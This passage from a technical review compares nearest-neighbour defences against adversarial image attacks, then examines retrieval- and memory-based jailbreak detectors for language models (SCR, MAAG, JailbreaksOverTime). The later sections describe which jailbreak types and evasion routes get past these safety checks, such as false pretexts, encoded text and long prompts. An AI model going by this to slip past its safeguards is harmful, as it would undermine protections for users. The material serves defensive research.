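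Sitawarin and Wagner then compared several defences on MNIST, using 100 correctly labelled digits for each. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack on the two networks without a neighbour search. One defence, by Dubey and colleagues, averages the network's outputs for the neighbours instead of counting their labels. The table gives the average length of the perturbations that fooled each defence.

| Defence | Standard accuracy | Attack of 2019 | Attack of 2020 |
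|---|---|---|---|
| Network, ordinary training | 98.78% | – | 1.40 |
| Network, adversarial training | 96.47% | – | 2.83 |
| Neighbours in pixels | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN, ordinary features | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained features | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| One layer, ordinary features | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| One layer, adversarially trained features | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
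| Dubey and colleagues, ordinary features | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained features | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Two of the neighbour defences looked more robust than the adversarially trained network under the 2019 attack, but none did under the 2020 attack. With ordinary features, the defence by Dubey and colleagues was even easier to fool than the network alone.

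However, the adversarially trained network also had the lowest standard accuracy. Adding a one-layer neighbour search to its features raised standard accuracy by about 2 points but reduced the perturbation needed for a successful attack from 2.83 to 2.30. This could be a reasonable trade-off, but it isn't the gain in robustness claimed for the defence.

The one-layer search is Sitawarin and Wagner's own defence, proposed in 2019. With k = 75 and adversarially trained features, fooling it on MNIST took an average perturbation of 3.04, compared with 2.91 for the network alone. The later test used k = 5 and newly trained networks, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.

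They did not repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which a neighbour search raised the necessary perturbation from 1.24 to 2.30. If the newer attack reduced 2.30 by 22%, as it did the one-layer result on MNIST, the perturbation would be about 1.8, still well above 1.24. The reduction on CIFAR-10 could be different, though.

The results of the new attack were also more favourable to credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner needed perturbations with an average length of 3.39 to fool the DkNN with at least about 98% of the neighbours in the wrong class, which corresponds to a credibility of 0.275 or more. That is almost twice the 1.75 needed for any wrong answer. Putting all the neighbours in the wrong class required 4.03. Changes this large were clearly visible and made the digits resemble the target class. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a good filter on MNIST, though a better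 attack could prove them wrong.

### The ASK loss as an attack

The evidence closest to DAEkNN comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*. Two of the DAEkNN paper's three authors, Wang and Hero, worked on it with Chen, the third, and others. Their adversarial soft k-nearest-neighbour (ASK) loss measures how close an input is to its neighbours in each class. For class c, let d_c be the average distance in a layer's features from the input to K nearby examples of that class. With a scaling constant τ, the loss for an input of class y is

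L = −log [e^(−d_y/τ) / Σ_c e^(−d_c/τ)],

where the sum runs over all classes, including y. The fraction acts as a soft share of the vote for the right class. With two classes, τ = 1, d_y = 2 and a distance of 3 to the wrong class, the share is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If a perturbation makes both distances 2.5, the share falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. The loss changes smoothly throughout, so an attacker can raise it with the same kind of steps as PGD.

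Wang and colleagues attacked DkNNs on CIFAR-10 with clean images in the reference set. The features came from a VGG16 that they had trained adversarially with a budget of 4. The attacks used a budget of 8 and 20 steps, and the searches used K = 5 and cosine similarity. AdvKnn is an older attack that trains a small network to imitate the neighbour search. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Blocks searched | Sitawarin and Wagner's attack of 2019 | AdvKnn | ASK |
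|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| Block 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |

All three attacks target the neighbours, but accuracy is 13 to 26 points lower under ASK than under the other two. Targeting the neighbour search is therefore not enough to make an evaluation reliable. Raising ASK from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy in block 4 by less than 1 point, so the attack had nearly reached its limit, though a different attack could still lower accuracy further.

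Hiding the details of the search offered limited protection. When the attacker assumed K = 15 and the DkNN used K = 75, accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 40.8% when the attacker knew K. An attacker who didn't know whether the DkNN searched block 3 or block 4 could target both. This left accuracy at 38.6% for block 3 and 37.1% for block 4, only slightly higher than when the attack targeted the correct block alone.

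The ASK attack also reduced the accuracy of a raw-pixel neighbour search more than attacks on a network had. On MNIST, at a budget of 60, accuracy fell to 70.5% with K = 5. In the RAILS experiments, a pixel search had 85.54% accuracy under PGD on a network at the same budget. The classifiers were not identical, but the difference suggests that part of the apparent robustness of pixel neighbours came from using attacks that did not target the neighbour search.

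The labels of a clean image's neighbours largely predicted whether an attack on it would fail. Of the images on which ASK failed, 87% originally had 50 nearest neighbours that all belonged to the right class, compared with only 23% of those on which it succeeded. The (b − a)/2 condition predicts this for inputs deep inside their own class.

### The same loss as a training method

Wang and colleagues also used the loss to train networks. Their defence generates one set of adversarial examples that attack the network's output and another set that attack the neighbours, then adjusts the weights to reduce both losses at once. On CIFAR-10, under the ASK attack on blocks 3 and 4, the DkNN's accuracy was 45.9% with this defence and 41.0% with ordinary adversarial training. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defence raised accuracy only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

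The size of the gain depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. On the same two blocks of the CIFAR-10 network, the measured gain is 17 points (from 54.9% to 72%) under Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack, but 2.4 points under AdvKnn. Both networks were least accurate under ASK, so the 4.9-point gain measured with it is the most trustworthy of the three, although the defence was trained against ASK.

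Training on neighbours also improved the network's own predictions, raising its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8 from 31.65% to 40.36%. These gains come entirely from better features, and the reference set contained no adversarial examples at test time.

### How much of DAEkNN's accuracy would remain?

Wang and colleagues tested DAEkNN with a PGD attack that did not account for the neighbour vote. Under this attack, a search for clean neighbours scored 46.66%, compared with 31.62% for the adversarially trained network alone.

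The ASK experiments give a rough idea of how much of this 15-point gap is due to the attack's target. They used the same architecture, training budget, test budget and blocks as DAEkNN, and PGD left the network's output at almost the same accuracy, 31.65%. The ASK attack left the clean-neighbour search at 39.26% with Euclidean distance, DAEkNN's default. If the two networks behave alike, the search's advantage over the network's output falls from 15 points to about 8 when the attack targets the neighbours.

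This estimate combines results from separately trained networks. Wang and colleagues don't state K for DAEkNN, and the ASK tests stored 20,000 training images instead of all 50,000. Still, the whole gap is unlikely to survive. In the ASK experiments with Euclidean distance, searching a single block scored 32% to 35%, hardly better than the network. Most of the remaining advantage came from combining two blocks, which forces an attacker to mislead both with one perturbation.

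The further 3.82 points that DAEkNN gained from adversarial copies are harder to judge, because the ASK experiments stored only clean examples. The copies matched the attack used in the test, but an attacker who targets the combined vote could steer an input away from helpful copies or towards copies of a wrong class.

DAEkNN's weights may even make this easier, because they change smoothly with distance and so provide a gradient that an ordinary vote lacks. In the earlier example of an attacked 3, DAEkNN gave the right label only because the adversarial neighbours were closer than the clean ones. An attacker could change the output to 8 by making the clean group closer, without replacing any neighbours. An attack on the full weighted vote would show how often this works. Until someone reports one, 50.48% is best read as an upper limit.

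### When the attacker moves again

Wang and colleagues suggest storing copies from several attacks and hardening strengths, to prepare DAEkNN for attacks it hasn't seen. The difficulty is that the defender has to choose the reference set first. Let e(R, x′) be 1 if a classifier with reference set R mislabels x′, and 0 otherwise. A test with one fixed attack δ₀ measures

E[e(R, x + δ₀(x))],

but an attacker who knows R can aim for

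E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of e(R, x + δ)],

which is at least as large. If the defender adds copies of the new attacked images, R changes and the attacker can search again. The new copies may even provide new targets, as they did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Ge and colleagues make the general point that adversarial examples will exist as long as a classifier disagrees with human perception on some inputs.

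Adversarial training partly answers this objection because it generates new attacks against each version of the network. DAEkNN's features benefit from this, but it computes its stored copies only once. The ASK defence goes further by training against attacks that target the neighbours.

Even then, the protection depends on the perturbations allowed in training. Hagai and Weiss bypassed one network's adversarial training by limiting the perturbation's total length instead of the change to each pixel. Wang and colleagues argue that lowering the ASK loss should also help against unfamiliar attacks, because it raises a lower bound on the information that an attacked input shares with stored examples of its own class. But the bound is an average over a given distribution of attacked inputs, and a new attack changes that distribution.

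A certified radius avoids the problem because it covers every perturbation up to a stated length, whatever method the attacker uses. Sitawarin and Wagner built one for a one-neighbour search that stored only clean MNIST digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, whose encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The encoder therefore never increases the distance between two inputs, so the (b − a)/2 guarantee in its features also holds in pixels.

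With the neighbour search in the encoder's first layer, standard accuracy was 97.01% and the average certified length was 0.86. The guarantee covered 80% of test digits for perturbations up to a length of 0.5, 36% up to 1 and 7% up to 1.5. The paper's own attack needed an average length of 1.82, so the true average length needed to change a prediction lies between 0.86 and 1.82. Searching in deeper layers weakened the guarantee, while searching in raw pixels gave a slightly higher average certified length of 0.96.

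These certified lengths are small compared with the budgets in most of the MNIST experiments. A digit has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4. If every pixel can change, a certificate for length 0.5 covers all perturbations only up to about 0.018 per pixel. Sitawarin and Wagner also say that larger datasets would need networks that are better at limiting how much distances grow without shrinking the gaps between classes.

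## Do language-model defences that look up stored examples face the same problem?

These defences do face the same problem, although how badly depends on how much a new attack resembles the stored ones. Adding a few examples of a new attack usually helps against more attacks of the same type. Researchers have seldom tested these defences against attackers who know how the look-up works, so it is less clear how well the defences would hold up in that case.

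### From images to prompts

Here the attacks are jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. They usually disguise the request, for example with a fictional role or a false reason for asking. The disguise changes the text, but the request is still harmful, just as an attacked picture of a truck still shows a truck. Jailbreaks therefore also produce a covariate shift.

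A defence might store plain requests for malicious software under the label "harmful" and ordinary programming questions under "harmless". If a new prompt asks for malicious software but presents it as a routine programming task, its closest neighbours may well be the programming questions, and the look-up would then label it harmless. Storing a few disguised requests as "harmful" could correct this, much as DAEkNN stores attacked images under their original labels.

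The parallel is weaker for the attacker's limits, because image attacks have a perturbation budget and text has no agreed equivalent. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Without such a limit, the (b − a)/2 condition and the covering argument can't guarantee that a prompt gets the right label.

PGD can generate new adversarial images as soon as a defence changes, but many jailbreaks are templates that people write by hand, post online and reuse for months with different harmful requests. A defender who stores an early use of a template therefore has a chance of recognising later ones.

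### How quickly do jailbreaks change?

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this shift with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Most of the jailbreaks came from saved copies of a website where people posted and voted on templates. For each day, they drew ten templates, favouring those with many votes or fast-rising vote counts, and combined each with a different harmful request. They assume that p(y|x) stays fixed.

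A small language model, fine-tuned on the first month of labelled data to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Its training data went out of date just as a fixed reference set would, even though the model doesn't look up examples.

This loss is small compared with the one PGD caused in the DkNN. But PGD searches for inputs that cause errors, whereas Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it, so their result measures how jailbreaks drift as people invent and share them.

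Retraining the detector every week removed most of the loss. In one version, people labelled all the new prompts. In the other, called self-training, the detector learned from its own labels for them. The table gives the share of jailbreaks detected over the nine months, with thresholds set to flag either 1% or 0.1% of harmless prompts.

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
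| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

A nearest-neighbour example helps explain why self-training can work. Suppose the reference set has a harmful example at 0 on a line and a harmless one at 10. In the first week, a jailbreak appears at 3. It is closer to 0, so the classifier labels it harmful and stores it. The next week, a jailbreak appears at 6, which is 3 away from the stored jailbreak and 4 away from the harmless example, so the classifier labels it harmful too. Without the example at 3, it would have labelled the second jailbreak harmless.

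If the jailbreaks had jumped straight to 6, the classifier would have labelled the first one harmless and stored it under that label. The next one at 6 would then have had a mislabelled neighbour right beside it. Self-training therefore works only if the change is gradual and the first labels are good.

The experiments support this. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it detected 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained. With human labels, monthly retraining still detected 99.8% of jailbreaks.

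The dataset's design probably also helped, because its roughly 3,000 jailbreaks used only 76 templates from the website, an average of about 39 uses each. A detector retrained every week would often have seen a template before, with a different harmful request attached. This repetition is realistic for jailbreaks that people share, but it makes the test easier than one in which every attack is new.

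The continuously retrained detector caught only 9% and 12% of the prompts from two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the dataset. For such cases, Piet and colleagues propose a second system that doesn't depend on resemblance to earlier attacks. If a prompt produces a harmful response, the system separates the disguise from the request and tries the disguise with ten other harmful requests. It raises an alarm if the responses cover at least five different categories of harm.

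This system caught 40% and 59% of the new attacks. On the original dataset, it flagged 1% of harmless prompts and 81.5% of jailbreak attempts, including 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful response. It is less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks, but it could find new ones for people to check and add to the training data.

### Adding attacked examples to the context

A language model can also use stored examples without retraining. In-context learning puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, and the model follows them to label a new input. A retriever can choose the examples most similar to that input. The pool that the retriever searches serves as the reference set in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024).

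The study used six text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The attacks introduced typing errors or replaced words with similar ones. Yu and colleagues measured the attack success rate as the share of the original accuracy that an attack removes, so a drop from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The rate averaged 59.0% across three attacks on the input with randomly chosen examples, and 54.1% with the best of three retrievers.

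Another method combines the model's own prediction with a nearest-neighbour vote. Its attack success rate on altered inputs was 56.6%, slightly lower than with random examples. When an attacker altered the examples in the prompt instead, the rate was 77.2%, compared with 24.1% for random examples without a vote. The method represents each input by the model's output after reading the prompt, so altered examples can change which neighbours it finds.

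Yu and colleagues' defence, DARD, adds attacked samples to the pool of examples it retrieves from. This is the closest counterpart to adding adversarial examples to a nearest-neighbour reference set, except that a language model uses the retrieved examples instead of counting their labels. They report that DARD reduces the attack success rate by 15% and maintains accuracy on ordinary inputs. These tasks contain no harmful requests, so accuracy on ordinary inputs is the nearest equivalent to a false-alarm rate.

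Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, later tested models against an attacker with full access to the model and the stored examples. These models classify rows of a table, such as loan applications, by comparing them with up to 10,000 labelled rows supplied as context. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the context changes between tasks.

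Their defence attacks one part of the context at a time and replaces the original rows with the attacked ones, keeping the same labels. It then attacks the next part using the updated context, and repeats the process over several rounds. Unlike in DAEkNN, each new attack is computed against the current reference set.

On a credit-scoring dataset, the defence raised accuracy under attack for one of the two classes from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. It worked better than adversarially training the model's weights and leaving the context unchanged. This differs from DAEkNN, where most of the gain came from better features. But the best adversarially trained conventional model reached 81.5% on the same data.

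More clean data did not solve the problem here either. When Djilani and colleagues increased the context from 1,000 to 10,000 clean rows, robustness usually changed little, but on the credit data it fell sharply for one of the two models they tested.

### Retrieving examples of refusals

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, apply the same idea to jailbreaks. Their method, SCR, changes what the model reads before it answers:

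1. Store 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each followed by a refusal.
2. When someone identifies a new type of jailbreak, apply it to some harmful requests and store the results, again with refusals.
3. For each incoming prompt, find the four stored requests with the most similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).
4. Insert these requests and their refusals before the prompt, and let the model answer.

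SCR's stored examples all end in a refusal, so a vote among the nearest neighbours would reject every prompt, including harmless ones. SCR instead relies on the model to determine whether the examples are relevant.

Chen and colleagues first tested whether examples of one attack help against another. Without a defence, three small open models gave harmful answers to 53.4% of jailbreak prompts that used a false pretext. A fixed set of ordinary refusals lowered this to 40.6%. Examples of the model refusing a different type of jailbreak lowered it only to 42.5%. The stored examples had to match the attack, as one would expect if the shift between attack types were the problem.

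For two of the three new types tested, storing 8 to 16 examples was enough for nearly all the retrieved requests to be of the right type, even among 50,000 others. Retrieval was less accurate for translated requests, which Chen and colleagues attribute to other multilingual prompts already in the store.

The main experiment used 100 stored examples of each new type and 100 others for testing. The percentages are attack success rates, averaged over the three models.

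| Type of jailbreak | No defence | Fixed refusals | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| False pretext | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Request disguised as another task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Chen and colleagues write that four examples in the prompt bring the average success rate of attacks below 10%, but the rate for false-pretext prompts was still about twice that. The look-up found the right type of example almost every time, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. The models probably failed to follow the examples. One of the three models gave harmful answers to 32.6% of the false-pretext prompts.

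Storing plainly worded requests may be enough to defend against some attacks. SCR lowered the success rate from 34.9% to 2.5% for attacks that add a machine-generated string to a request, apparently without any examples of that attack in the store. The original request remains readable in such a prompt, so a stored plain request can still be a close neighbour.

The evidence on harmless prompts is limited. SCR changed the models' average scores on tests of programming, arithmetic and general knowledge by less than 4 points, but few of those questions resemble a harmful request. A fairer test would count how often the models refuse harmless prompts that do, such as a question about how to recognise a scam. Chen and colleagues don't report this rate.

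They also report no attack designed to mislead the look-up. Two of their attacks repeatedly revise a prompt to get a harmful answer, but neither tries to control which examples the look-up finds. SCR lowered their success rates from 33.3% to 15.9% and from 29.8% to 10.1%. Even if an attacker misled the look-up, it would still return refusals, because the store contains nothing else. If SCR then did no better than a fixed set of refusals, the false-pretext attack would succeed about 41% of the time instead of 20%.

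### A memory of past prompts

MAAG (Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard) is closer to a DkNN, because it classifies each prompt by comparing features from inside a language model. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, modelled it on the immune system's memory of earlier infections. Its memory holds the features of past prompts, labelled as attacks or harmless. A new prompt goes through four steps:

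1. Compute the prompt's features at the layer where stored attacks and stored harmless prompts are least similar on average.
2. Find the most similar examples of each kind.
3. Average the features of the retrieved attacks and, separately, those of the retrieved harmless prompts. Choose the label whose average is more similar to the new prompt.
4. Ask another language model to draft a response, and a further one to check whether the draft and the label are appropriate. If they aren't, send the draft back for correction.

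MAAG then saves the features and the final verdict in a short-term memory, which the search doesn't use. Only new kinds of attack and "high-quality" examples move to long-term memory, where later searches can find them. This is meant to keep bad examples out of the search, but Leng and colleagues don't explain how MAAG assesses quality or test what happens when someone submits misleading prompts. If the final check misclassified a jailbreak as harmless, MAAG could store it under the wrong label and make the next jailbreak harder to catch.

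The memory did help against repeated attacks. Over ten rounds, detection improved on all three test sets, but it stayed roughly constant when the researchers switched off the memory updates.

The paper's main results are lower than the 98% accuracy given in its summary. Averaged over six types of attack, accuracy ranged from about 70% to 93% across five language models, with an overall mean of 83%. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, averaged 61%.

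These accuracies appear to be detection rates on attacks alone. The paper also reports F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that catches a fraction a of the attacks and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 2a/(1 + a), and nearly all of MAAG's F1 scores match this formula to within rounding. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 100% on a test made up only of attacks. Leng and colleagues describe false alarms as rare on three other test sets, but give no rate in the text.

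They also tested the look-up and the response check separately, using features from Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini for the response check. These are the shares of attacks detected:

| Type of attack | Look-up only | Response check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated suffix | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| Machine-generated template | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Assigned persona | 72% | 57% | 76% |
| Request split into parts | 55% | 75% | 65% |
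| Encoded text | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Less common language | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Average | 50% | 71% | 70% |

The look-up improved detection of four types of attack and reduced it for two, so on average the response check did as well without it. Using GPT-4 as the checker, with no look-up, raised the average to 78%, so a better checker helped more than the look-up did.

Like the DkNN's accuracy under PGD, the look-up's 0% on encoded text is too low to be chance, so the encoded prompts must have been consistently closer to the stored harmless prompts than to the stored attacks. Adding encoded attacks to the memory might solve the problem if it contained none. If it already contained some, the features must be at fault, and a larger memory would probably not help much.

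None of the six attacks was designed to bring a prompt's features closer to those of stored harmless prompts. An attacker with a copy of the language model could try this, as Sitawarin and Wagner did with images. Text is harder to adjust than pixels because it changes in whole words or characters, but some jailbreaks already use a model's gradients to choose them.

Long prompts may cause a different problem. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences, none of which requires retraining, on ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. One compares each prompt's embedding with those of known harmful prompts. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with extended chains of reasoning consistently got past them.

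A look-up defence may miss a harmful request in a long prompt because one embedding represents the whole prompt. If a harmful request takes up two lines of a five-page story, the embedding may resemble those of other stories more than those of short harmful requests. The defence could search for neighbours of each passage separately, but this would give it more chances to raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per passage, a harmless prompt of 20 passages would trigger an alarm about 18% of the time if the errors were independent.
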